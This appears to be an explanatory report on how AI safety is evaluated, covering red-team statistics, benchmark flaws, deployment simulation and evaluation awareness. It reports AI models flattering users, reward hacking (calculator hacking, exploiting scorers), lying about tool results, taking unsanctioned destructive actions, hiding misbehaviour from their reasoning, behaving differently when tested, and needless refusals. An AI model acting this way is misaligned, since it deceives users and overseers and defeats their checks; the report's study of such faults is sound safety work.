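According to Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), safety tests help determine whether a model is ready to deploy, which safeguards it ships with and what the next round of safety training should cover. When the company calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means the model scored better on a set of tests. Companies publish many of the results in a system card, a long document that accompanies a release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, for example, covers safeguards, honesty,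 user wellbeing and the model's behaviour as an agent.

In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute describes a cycle of testing, fixing and retesting before a release decision. This is a sensible way to improve a model, but once developers use prompts to guide fixes, those prompts are no longer held-out data.

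Developers can also choose which tests to report. In *HELM Safety*, Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) cite a count of 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018. By March 2024, evaluations of leading models had used only 12 of them. The team responded by running the same five benchmarks on 24 models. A newer attempt at a common standard, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), combines four public benchmarks with a test of whether refusals withstand common tricks. It also counts refusals of harmless requests, so a model can't get a top score by refusing everything.

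### The evidence in a clean run

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a clean run, one with no harmful responses, should change an evaluator's mind. The calculation assumes that a model is either high-risk, giving harmful responses to a share p_u of prompts, or acceptable, giving them to a smaller share p_s. If the n prompts in the test are independent, a high-risk model produces a clean run with probability (1 − p_u)ⁿ and an acceptable one with probability (1 − p_s)ⁿ.

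The odds of high risk are the probability that the model is high-risk divided by the probability that it is acceptable. By Bayes' rule, a clean run changes them as follows:

new odds = old odds × [(1 − p_u)/(1 − p_s)]ⁿ

A factor close to 1 means the test provides almost no evidence, and a factor close to 0 is strong evidence that the risk is acceptable.

An evaluator who starts with even odds that a model is high-risk might see no failures on AdvBench's 520 prompts. If a high-risk model fails on 1% of prompts (p_u) and an acceptable one on 0.5% (p_s), the factor is 0.07, and the probability of high risk falls from 50% to 7%. If p_u is 0.1% and p_s is 0.05%, the factor is 0.77, and the probability falls only to 44%. The acceptable model fails half as often as the high-risk one in both cases, but the second clean run is weaker evidence because a high-risk model would produce it 59% of the time.

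Kaur calls that 59% the probability of false certification. Keeping it below 5% takes 299 prompts when the harm rate is 1%, about what the rule of three gives. The table shows how many prompts a clean run needs for this change in the odds and for larger ones, with p_s always half of p_u.

| Aim | p_u = 1% | p_u = 0.1% | p_u = 0.01% | p_u = 0.001% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Odds of high risk halved | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
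| False certification below 5% | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Odds divided by 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Odds divided by 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

Which row a developer needs depends on how bad a mistake would be. If releasing a high-risk model is 100 times as bad as needlessly delaying an acceptable one, the developer should release only when the odds of high risk are 1 to 100 or lower. A developer who starts from even odds needs the last row to reach that threshold.

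Requiring zero harmful responses also rejects many acceptable models. At a true harm rate of 0.5%, a model has a 78% chance of at least one harmful response in 299 prompts, and a 93% chance in 520. A test that allowed a few failures would be fairer, but it would need more prompts to reject high-risk models as reliably.

Kaur takes 100,000 prompts as the practical limit. If N is that limit, τ the factor by which the odds must change and r the ratio p_s/p_u, the lowest harm rate that a clean run can address is

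p_min ≈ −ln τ / (N × (1 − r))

With r = 0.5, the p_min for halving the odds is about 0.0014%, or one harmful response in 72,000. If harmful responses are rarer than that, even 100,000 clean responses don't halve the odds. The p_min for dividing the odds by 100 is about one in 11,000. Kaur argues that developers would need other kinds of evidence if help with chemical or biological weapons is this rare, but doesn't claim that it is, because the true rates are largely unknown.

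The figure of 100,000 is an assumption about budgets, and a large company could afford more model responses than that. Independent prompts are harder to obtain, because test writers often produce many variants of one template. A standard correction divides the number of prompts by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the average number of prompts per template and ρ the correlation between responses to prompts from the same template. With ten prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, 520 prompts are worth about 274 independent ones. With 25 per template they are worth about 153. Either number is below the 299 needed at a harm rate of 1%. The correction is approximate, and Kaur didn't measure the correlation in AdvBench.

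Repeated responses to one prompt raise the same problem. The model card for Claude 2, an Anthropic model from 2023, reports harmful responses to four of 328 prompts, a rate of 1.2% with a 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. But the testers sampled five responses to each prompt, and the card doesn't report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. The rate per response, which is the rate that matters to users, could be anywhere from 0.24%, if one response to each of the four prompts was harmful, to 1.2%, if all five were.

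### Eight test suites

Kaur applied these calculations to eight widely used test suites. The last column below gives each suite's chance of detecting a drop in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%.

| Suite | Prompts | Chance of a clean run if the harm rate is 1% | Chance of a clean run if it is 0.1% | Chance of detecting a halving from 1% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| XSTest | 250 | 8.1% | 77.9% | 14.9% |
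| HarmBench | 400 | 1.8% | 67.0% | 18.7% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 0.5% | 59.4% | 22.6% |
| SafetyBench (Chinese subset) | 2,100 | under 0.1% | 12.2% | 59.3% |

Seven of the eight suites have at least 299 prompts, enough to keep the chance of false certification below 5% when the true harm rate is 1%. None is large enough to do so at a rate of 0.1%. Comparing two models is even harder. If the harm rate on AdvBench halves from 1% to 0.5%, the expected number of harmful responses falls from about five to about three, a difference that could easily arise by chance. An 80% chance of detecting it would require 3,679 prompts for each model.

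The audit uses assumed harm rates, so it tests only whether the suites are large enough. Two of the suites don't count harmful responses. XSTest uses 250 harmless prompts to measure needless refusals, and SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions. Kaur includes them because developers cite all eight suites as support for the same kind of claim. In nine public documents about leading models, Kaur found only one result that gave exact numbers for both harmful responses and trials.

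### What a refusal rate measures

Refusal rates can have poor construct validity. Anthropic gives the example of a test that counts refusals in conversations about suicide. A model that refuses every question would get a perfect score while failing to direct anyone to help. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* quotes the company calling this refusal "itself, a failure". For biology and cybersecurity, Anthropic recommends that models help with legitimate requests and withhold the operational details that would enable harm.

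Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found three main faults.

- 170 of them (81%) test only for risks that researchers already know well, with triggers fixed in advance. Only two look for entirely unforeseen behaviour.
- 166 (79%) rely mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail rates. Only 36 distinguish levels of severity, and 14 of those give a principled reason for their levels.
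- Many use a stand-in for harm, such as a toxicity score or a refusal rate. Halving a toxicity score doesn't necessarily halve the harm to people.

Some gaps in coverage are unavoidable because a fixed test can only score what its makers thought of. The larger problem is that readers treat the result as a measure of overall safety. Only 72 of the 210 benchmarks specify which risks they leave out.

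Refusal rates also don't reflect how often people make each kind of request. For each category of request, Yu and colleagues propose multiplying the share that a model doesn't refuse by the category's share of real conversations. Their example uses Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, and WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. The last column shows the results of their formula.

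| Category | Refusal rate on the benchmark | Share of real queries | Unrefused requests per million queries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 11 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 69 |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | 1,500 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | 9,000 |

Yu and colleagues print different results for the last two rows, about 11,500 and 1,200, which don't follow from their formula. With the corrected figures, the model refuses sexual requests slightly more often than violent ones but lets through six times as many. The calculation assumes that the model refuses real requests as often as benchmark requests. It also leaves out severity, though 11 responses about self-harm could do more damage than 9,000 about sex.

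### Safetywashing

A safety score can also rise for reasons unrelated to safety work. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren and colleagues used ordinary ability tests to give each of dozens of models a single general ability score, then compared it with the models' results on various safety benchmarks. Scores on many of these benchmarks rose closely in line with general ability and the amount of computation used in training. A company could therefore train a larger model, do no additional safety work and still report progress on safety, the practice that gives the paper its name.

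Some safety benchmarks, such as SafetyBench, use multiple-choice questions. The correct option in one SafetyBench question is "Words of neglect, ridicule, or blame". A model that understands language better will answer more such questions correctly, but its score is weak evidence of how it responds to someone who wants help writing abuse.

A safety score that correlates highly with ability can still be useful. If more capable models make fewer mistakes about drug doses, people who ask about doses are safer. But the score is poor evidence that the developer has done anything about risks that greater ability leaves unchanged or increases. Yu and colleagues point out that GPT-5 outperforms the much older GPT-2 on ordinary tests but may be the more dangerous of the two, because it can help design weapons and GPT-2 can't.

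Later results suggest that the link with ability varies between tests. Gray Swan, an AI security start-up, measured how often models cheat by exploiting flaws in a scoring system instead of doing the task. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports rates from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which are among the most capable, had the seven lowest rates. But proprietary models from Google and SpaceXAI had the two highest, above those of openly available models, so general ability doesn't explain the ranking.

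A model can also become less safe while its ordinary benchmark scores stay about the same. The *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), cites an experiment in which researchers trained models further to sound warm or empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores were similar to those of the original models.

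### The tested model and the product

Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" for the difference between how a system performs in tests before release and how it performs in the real world. They see the warm models' errors as a sign that some harms appear only in deployment. But those errors showed up in an experiment, so a better test could have revealed them before release.

The Report also cites a medical study in which models with strong benchmark results gave clinically unsafe or ambiguous responses across more than 300,000 interactions that the Report describes as real. This shows that a good score doesn't rule out dangerous answers, but the Report doesn't give the rate of unsafe responses. Even a rate of one in 10,000 interactions would produce about 30 unsafe answers in a sample of that size.

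One cause of the gap is that companies test a model rather than the product people use. Most benchmark runs reach the model through an API, a connection for software. On a chat site, the company adds hidden instructions, filters and often web search. In *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026) put 198 questions from BBQ, a test of social bias, and 203 from SafetyBench to GPT-5.3 Instant through both OpenAI's API and the ChatGPT website. They asked each question three times with web search and three times without. The table shows the share of correct answers.

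| | API, no search | ChatGPT, no search | API, with search | ChatGPT, with search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BBQ | 81.9% | 79.1% | 77.8% | 75.9% |
| SafetyBench | 88.5% | 85.9% | 80.6% | 84.4% |

Search made the answers less accurate in every comparison. On SafetyBench it also reversed the ranking of the versions, so anyone testing through the API without search would have been wrong about which version performed better with search.

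Some of the variation was random. On BBQ without search, two API responses to the same question disagreed 8.9% of the time, and two ChatGPT responses disagreed 10.0% of the time. An API response and a ChatGPT response disagreed 13.0% of the time, so the choice between the API and ChatGPT also made a difference. With search on, only 4% of the web pages cited for a question appeared in both the API and ChatGPT responses.

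Encarnación and colleagues argue that a safeguard is useless if a user can get past it by asking again. Their evidence for this is weak, since the model declined to answer only six times, all on BBQ questions without search. BBQ questions test for bias and don't ask for dangerous help. The study shows that the product can differ from the tested model, but not that ChatGPT is more likely to help an attacker.

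Safety results from chat may not hold for agents, which use other software to carry out tasks. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) compared what models said with what they did, using 2,304 prompts. Some models refused an unsafe request in chat but carried it out when they could use a tool. In the worst cases, this happened with 66% of the requests the model had refused. The experiments also measured an internal signal associated with refusal, which was weaker in four of the five models when they were choosing an action. Restoring the signal prevented only a minority of the unsafe actions in four of the five, so the weak signal can't be the whole explanation.

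Conversations in real use can also be longer than those in a benchmark. Anthropic warns that people extract harmful information by gradual escalation, so a model that handles the first message well may fail by the fifth. In one of its examples, a user presents a romance scam as an attempt to find a partner for a recently widowed relative. Each question may look harmless, but together they reveal the plan. The company recommends having another AI model play the user and react to each response. The tested model fails if it responds inappropriately at any point.

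Under that rule, a model with a 1% chance of failing on each message would fail 4.9% of five-message conversations, even if the attacker never escalated. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) reports that 15 leading models ranked differently under single-message attacks than under longer ones, with some doing worse in longer conversations and others better. Cisco also found that changing whether a model reasons before it answers could substantially change its results.

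Benchmark prompts differ from ordinary requests. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real chatbot queries, using two measures of text similarity. On both, the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. Prompts written to imitate attackers should differ from ordinary queries, and the comparison doesn't show how well they match real attacks. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks. Developers can get closer to everyday use by replaying real conversations with a new model, though a model may behave differently if it detects a test.

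Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, conclude that safety is a property of the whole deployed system, including its memory, tools and human supervisors. Their article proposes a framework but reports no new measurements. The system around a model can also make it safer. Some developers switch off the usual safeguards during tests to measure the model's own behaviour, so their products may be safer than the scores suggest.

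### What benchmarks do well

Kaur's paper largely defends benchmarks. A clean AdvBench run at a harm rate of 1% divides the odds of high risk by about 14, which Kaur considers a stronger claim than any in current system cards. Medicine faced a similar problem when drug regulators treated small trials without side effects as proof of safety. The regulators kept the trials but began to require that they be large enough to support the claims.

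Benchmarks are also good at catching regressions, meaning failures that a new version introduces. If an update raises the rate of harmful responses from 1% to 8%, the expected count on AdvBench rises from five to 42, too large an increase to attribute to chance. The test takes little enough computing to run on every version, so the developer can find the fault before any user does.

Testing both versions on the same prompts makes the comparison more sensitive than Kaur's figures suggest, because those figures are for separate samples. Suppose an update turns ten refusals into harmful responses and no harmful responses into refusals. If changes in either direction were equally likely, the chance of all ten going this way would be about one in 1,000. Using the same prompts helps little with rarer harms, because at rates of 1% and 0.5%, only a handful of the 520 prompts would get a different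 result.

Even a small test can reveal large differences between models. Gray Swan's comparison used 25 scenarios, which is plenty to distinguish a cheating rate of 0.8% from one of 62.8%. The comparison is much weaker evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra cheats less than Claude Opus 5.5, which had a rate of 4.1%, because a single unusual scenario could account for the gap.

Human or automated attackers who adapt to the model's responses can provide more evidence than a fixed list of prompts. In Kaur's illustration, a team of attackers succeeds against 90% of high-risk models and 10% of acceptable ones. If the team fails, the odds that the model is high-risk fall by a factor of nine. At a harm rate of 0.1%, a fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 clean responses to lower the odds as much. But if the team also succeeds against 85% of acceptable models, its failure lowers the odds by only a third.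 Developers therefore need to know how often the team succeeds against both kinds of model, and they almost never report this.

A failure can be informative even in a very small test. But when an evaluator is estimating how often a model causes harm, the strength of the evidence from one harmful response depends on how many the evaluator expected. Suppose a high-risk model responds harmfully to 0.1% of prompts and a low-risk model to 0.05%. A single harmful response in 520 prompts then multiplies the odds that the model is high-risk by 1.54. If the rates are instead 1% and 0.5%, the same result multiplies those odds by 0.15, because a high-risk model would be expected to fail about five times.

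One reproduced example is strong evidence that a model can produce a particular harmful output, whatever the sample size. If the test procedure would report such a failure only 5% of the time when the model can't produce the output, a reproduced failure multiplies the odds that it can by up to 20. A thousand refusals barely change those odds if the output is rare. A reproduced failure doesn't show how often users will meet the problem or whether the product's filters would block it, but it gives the developer a specific fault to fix and a prompt to retry on every later version.

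## Forecasting a chat model's behaviour before release

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers use the term sycophancy for this tendency to please the user. OpenAI began to restore the previous version on 28 April.

### What the tests of GPT-4o missed

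OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update did well in most of the company's checks. Its results on fixed test sets, which covered maths, coding, chat and personality, generally looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the update to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users. The people who tried the update seemed to like it.

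The warning came from expert testers, who talk to each model before release. Some said this model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and didn't identify sycophancy as the problem. The safety tests that could block a release mainly checked whether the model would help malicious users, and no release test measured sycophancy. OpenAI weighed the testers' impressions against the quantitative results and released the model because users had liked it. It later called this the wrong decision.

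A larger A/B test would probably have given the same result. The test counted thumbs-up ratings among its measures, and people sometimes prefer replies that agree with them. The update had also added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signals, so a model that learned to win approval through flattery could do well in both training and testing. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, had together weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

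OpenAI then added tests for sycophancy and promised to block releases over behavioural problems even when the metrics looked good. AFP's *OpenAI Cancels Release Of Newest Model Due To Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the company withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, which had improved in some respects but fell short in internal tests of whether it stayed within its authorised tasks and how it reported its work.

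A sycophancy test can detect only sycophancy, so OpenAI has also begun testing new models on a random sample of real user requests.

### Replaying past conversations

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe a backtest in the literal sense. It has six steps:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model and remove identifying details.
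2. Cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages.
3. Have the new model write the next reply.
4. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has tracked before.
5. Have another language model, the grader, label each reply for every tracked kind of misbehaviour. The share of replies with a given label is the forecast, which the developer then freezes.
6. After release, apply the same grader to real conversations with the new model and compare.

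Suppose a user asked GPT-5.2 to fix a spreadsheet formula, tried the answer and wrote back that it didn't work. The simulation keeps the whole conversation and has GPT-5.4 write the next reply.

Waymo's replays of fatal crashes contained only situations that human drivers had handled badly. This sample consists mostly of conversations in which the old model did nothing wrong, so it can also reveal faults that only the new model has.

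The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4 and the rest with three earlier models. The researchers tracked 20 categories of unwanted behaviour. Eleven covered harmful content, such as hate or help with violence, and nine covered other faults, mostly forms of dishonesty.

The team publicly filed its first forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. After the release, the team made the simulation more realistic and filed new forecasts on 20 April, one day before any member looked at the outcomes. The main results use the April forecasts. The forecasts for earlier models are retrospective.

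### Predicting the direction of change

Developers first want to know whether a problem will become more or less common. The study compared the simulation with OpenAI's existing test, a set of hard prompts taken from conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. When a problem's real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the hard prompts.

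These percentages are 12 and seven out of 13 cases, pooled over three releases and limited to harmful content. The simulation's lead of five cases comes from three on extremism and two on help with violent crime. In the extremism cases, every model had a perfect score on the hard prompts, so that test predicted no change, and the study counted this as wrong. Thirteen cases are too few for a precise comparison, but the extremism result shows a weakness of the older test, because a test that every model passes can't reveal a change. Over all 27 cases, including those with small changes, the simulation was right 20 times and the hard prompts 16 times.

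### Comparison with a forecast of no change

The simulation also had a simpler competitor, which assumes that GPT-5.4 will misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2 did. To compare the two, Williams and colleagues used this score:

score = −[K × ln p + (N − K) × ln(1 − p)] / N

Here p is the forecast rate, N is the number of real replies checked, and K is the number the grader labelled. A lower score is better, and a very low forecast rate for a common fault gets a heavy penalty.

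The simulation scored better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66 in a test of whether it was better). The table shows cases per 100,000 replies for three categories in which the simulation did well and three in which it did badly.

| Category | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lying about tools, such as inventing a search result | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
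| Asking needless questions instead of doing the task | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Stating facts that its own reasoning calls untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The study also reports a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and actual rates, on a logarithmic scale, over 60 pairs of category and release. A high correlation is easy to get here because some categories are more than 100 times as common as others, so a forecaster only needs to know which are common and which are rare. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation calculated from the published rates is 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for the assumption of no change. The median error is a factor of about 1.5 for both.

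The simulation beat the assumption of no change in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in three of the other nine. Part of this advantage is built into the comparison, because a forecast of no change must be wrong by at least that factor in all 11. Nobody knows before release which categories will change that much. But developers most need to know about large changes. For example, the rate of lying about tools tripled, and the simulation forecast the new rate almost exactly.

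At first, the April forecasts of rates clearly beat those derived from hard prompts (p = 0.006). After seeing the outcomes, the team found and corrected errors in its data, which raised the p-value to 0.047. Williams and colleagues therefore don't present the result as confirmed. The March forecasts, the only ones made before release, were not significantly better than either competing method.

### Calculator hacking and the sources of error

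In calculator hacking, a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for something. This is a form of reward hacking, where a model learns to earn credit in training without doing what its developers wanted. OpenAI's models began doing this with GPT-5.1. The researchers later simulated that release and found that their automated search for new faults would have caught the problem in advance. It was the only significant new fault they knew of in the ChatGPT conversations they studied, so the search's record rests on one success.

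The simulation underestimated GPT-5.4's rate of calculator hacking by a factor of 21. It predicted that the rate would fall to about a sixth of GPT-5.2's, but the actual rate tripled.

An error like this can have two causes. The simulator may differ from the real ChatGPT, or people may have different conversations with the new model than they had with the old one. To separate the causes, the researchers ran a second simulation after the release, in which GPT-5.4 rewrote replies in its own real conversations. If r(A→B) is the rate when model A continues conversations from model B, then

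forecast / actual rate = [r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4→5.4)] × [r(5.4→5.4) / actual rate]

Both rates in the first bracket come from the same model in the same simulator, so their ratio measures the effect of changed conversations. In the second bracket, the model and the conversations are the same, so any difference comes from the simulator. If changed conversations double the forecast and the simulator halves it, the two errors cancel and the forecast is right by accident.

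Most of the largest errors came from the simulator. With a perfect simulator, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5, so for calculator hacking the simulator must account for a factor of at least eight. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was a difference, since dealt with, between the software that generated the simulated replies and the software behind ChatGPT. If they are right, that is good news for later forecasts, because a developer can repair its own software but can't control what users will ask.

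This analysis needs real conversations with the new model, so it comes too late for the release decision. But a developer can check the simulator on the old model before then. For harassment, GPT-5.2's simulated rate was 37.6 per 100,000 and its real rate was 56.0. GPT-5.4's simulated rate was 36.5. If the simulator underestimates harassment by the same proportion for both models, the corrected forecast for GPT-5.4 is 56.0 × 36.5/37.6, or about 54. The real rate was 63.4, so the correction would have removed most of the error. It would fail if the new model behaved in a new way that the simulator reproduced poorly, such as using its browser differently.

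OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) uses comparisons of this kind, with one simulation for each model. It forecasts that GPT-5.6 Sol will produce disallowed sexual content in about 0.07% of replies, up from 0.05%, and harmful replies about mental health in 0.02%, down from 0.03%. The simulator's median error for GPT-5.5 was a factor of 1.2. However, these figures cover only disallowed content and exclude calculator hacking.

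The same system card says that OpenAI couldn't fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had since changed the simulation too much. This is a serious gap, since a record of checked forecasts is the main reason to trust a new one. OpenAI says it will make such checks a priority.

A single model's rates of misbehaviour change from week to week. In the median category, this change was larger than the difference between one model and the next, although OpenAI's adjustments to its hidden instructions may explain part of the weekly variation. The researchers suggest using only the most recent conversations for future forecasts.

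### Real conversations look less like tests

A model that recognises a test may behave differently in it, so a forecast is more useful if the simulation resembles real use. In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), GPT-5.2 judged 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones to be tests. For ordinary tests, including public coding and maths benchmarks, the figure was between 98.9% and 100%. These were often recognisable from their format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py.

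The researchers also checked the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers, for signs that it recognised it was being tested. In real conversations, 0.12% of the chains of thought discussed how someone might grade or monitor the model, compared with 0.84% to 76% in ordinary tests. The simulated rates were within a factor of 2.6 of the real ones on every measure.

These results come from GPT-5.2 continuing its own conversations. In a real forecast, the earlier replies come from a different model, which might give the new model a clue. The study doesn't report recognition rates for that case.

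### Agents with simulated tools

An agent's work is harder to replay, because its next step depends on files, websites and other programs that may have changed since the original run. The developer also cannot safely give an unreleased model access to live systems, where it could do the damage that the test is meant to predict.

Williams and colleagues simulated tool use on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI's employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. Whenever the agent used a tool, another language model, the simulator, made up the result. To make the results realistic, the simulator could consult the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool results and read-only versions of network services. A judge model then saw a real and a simulated continuation of each task and had to pick the real one. The judge chose the simulated one 11.6% of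 the time when the simulator had none of these aids and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

The team had tuned the simulator against this judge over eight rounds, while also improving the judge, so the 49.5% figure may overstate the simulator's realism. A later simulation of GPT-6 Astra fooled a different judge 42.6% of the time.

That simulation, reported in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), replayed 54,218 coding tasks with two models. The grader flagged 34 serious actions by GPT-6 Astra and 73 by GPT-5.6 Sol. An action counts as serious if a reasonable user would probably not expect it and would strongly object, such as deleting cloud data without permission. GPT-6 Astra took 53% fewer of these actions (95% interval roughly 30% to 69%), a difference unlikely to be due to chance. But the result applies to use by OpenAI's own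 staff, and outside users give the agent different work.

GPT-6 Astra's reasoning also showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original conversations. Some of the difference may be due to the model, because a mix of other models produced the original conversations. After OpenAI removed the tasks in which either model had mentioned a test, GPT-6 Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags, but it could have recognised other tests without mentioning them.

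### What the replay leaves out

Like fixed benchmarks, the method cannot detect very rare harms. OpenAI puts the limit in these experiments at about one case in 200,000 messages.

The sample also leaves out much of what people do with OpenAI's models. It includes only users who let OpenAI use their chats to improve its models, and it excludes temporary chats, conversations with attached files, ChatGPT Enterprise accounts and all API use. People may well choose temporary chats for their most sensitive questions, so the forecasts may not hold for those chats.

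The grader is another weakness, because it is also a language model. It labels both the simulated and the real replies, so its mistakes can cancel out. If it overlooks half of all invented facts, the forecast and the measured outcome will both be half as high as they should be, and the comparison won't reveal the error. The comparison after release therefore tests how well the simulation predicts the grader's labels, not whether they are correct. For that, OpenAI relies on earlier validation of its graders.

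For several kinds of dishonesty, the grader also needs the model's chain of thought to tell a lie from a mistake. The GPT-6 Astra system card reports that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to reveal misbehaviour in its reasoning. A falling rate of detected lies could therefore mean that the model lies less or that its reasoning reveals fewer of its lies.

Nobody has published a test of whether the method would have caught the sycophantic GPT-4o. The method would have had one advantage over the fixed tests, since ordinary conversations were enough to bring out the flattery. But none of the 20 categories is specifically for sycophancy, so OpenAI would have depended on the search for new faults. The closest categories are encouraging emotional dependence and reinforcing delusions. For GPT-5.4, the simulation underestimated emotional dependence by a factor of three.

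The simulation also generates only one reply per conversation, so it can't show what weeks of flattery do to a user. OpenAI admitted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), its first statement on the update, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement when they simulated several turns, but they were estimating how often replies break rules, not how users change.

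### A version for outsiders

Only the developer has access to its users' conversations. Other researchers can instead use WildChat, a public set of conversations from 2023 and 2024 that volunteers shared in return for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Williams and colleagues had three newer models write the last reply in 100,000 of these conversations. The average forecast was off by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when they used recent private conversations. They also used WildChat to predict which of two models would have the lower rate in a category, and were right 63.9% of the time.

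Sheahan and Carroll extended the test to five OpenAI models in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (2026). GPT-5.1 engaged in calculator hacking about as often in the WildChat conversations as in real use, even though volunteers wrote those messages before the fault existed. An outsider who knew what to look for could therefore have found the fault.

Outsiders usually can't read a model's chain of thought, but hiding it from the grader raised the average error for the dishonesty categories only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. The error rose most for concealed uncertainty, where it roughly tripled.

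WildChat is a poor guide to how agents behave because most of its conversations are short and few involve tools. In the six categories most relevant to agents, such as false claims to have finished a task, the raw errors were about 37 times as large as in the other categories. That ratio can't be typical of each category, given the average error of 3.6, so a few extreme cases or a different way of averaging probably explains it. Newer public conversations that include tool use would help, but their owners would have to agree to share them.

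Researchers can also use public data to compare companies. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four developers and had GPT-5.4 judge whether each reply contained any misaligned behaviour. Eleven of the models also appeared in results from Petri, Anthropic's automated test for more serious misconduct, and the two rankings of those models were almost identical, with a rank correlation of 0.97. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that everyday faults and serious misconduct may tend to occur in the same models, or that Petri's overall score may itself depend mostly on everyday faults. If the second explanation is right, the agreement is much weaker evidence about serious misconduct.

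The judge may also favour models from its own company. Replacing GPT-5.4 with o3 as the judge hardly changed the ranking, but both are OpenAI models. WildChat results have been checked against real use only for OpenAI's models, so we don't know how well the method predicts the behaviour of other companies' products.

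## Models that recognise a test

In OpenAI's simulated coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it was probably in a test. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. Early worries about it were mostly about models that behave well only because they recognise the test. In 2026 researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind found that recognising a test can also make a model behave worse.

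### Same task, different behaviour

FourCastNet's failure on storms stronger than any in its training data was ordinary distribution shift. The model would make the same forecast from the same starting data in a hindcast as in real use, so testing it on such storms exposed the fault.

A language model processes everything in its prompt, including any signs that the task is staged, such as an invented company or a suspiciously neat dilemma. If the model's behaviour depends on those signs, it can act differently in two tasks that are identical in every way the tester cares about.

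*A Framework for Eval Awareness* distinguishes a model recognising a test from a test differing from deployment. A developer might test a model on designing a company's security systems, realistically enough that the model believes the job is real, and then deploy it in a different cybersecurity role. The test can still mislead the developer, but only because the two jobs differ.

To isolate the effect of recognition, researchers keep the task the same and add a line to the prompt about testing or review. Three sets of experiments did this:

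| Model | What the added line said | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | The task is part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour | Cheating fell from 34% to 7% of runs |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | The same | Cheating fell from 57% to 53% |
| Six models used as browser agents | The task is an evaluation | Successful attacks fell by 10.9 percentage points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Safety researchers will review the response | Refusals of harmful requests fell by about 34 points |
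| Qwen3-235B | The same | Refusals rose by 22 points |

The Fable results come from *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), which calls them very tentative. They cover one task, built to tempt the model into cheating. Across peralice's whole benchmark, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs, while Opus 5.5, the next best, cheated in about 30%. But Fable 5.2 also cheated on a task from an ordinary coding benchmark that happened to have exploitable flaws, so its lead may be smaller outside obvious traps.

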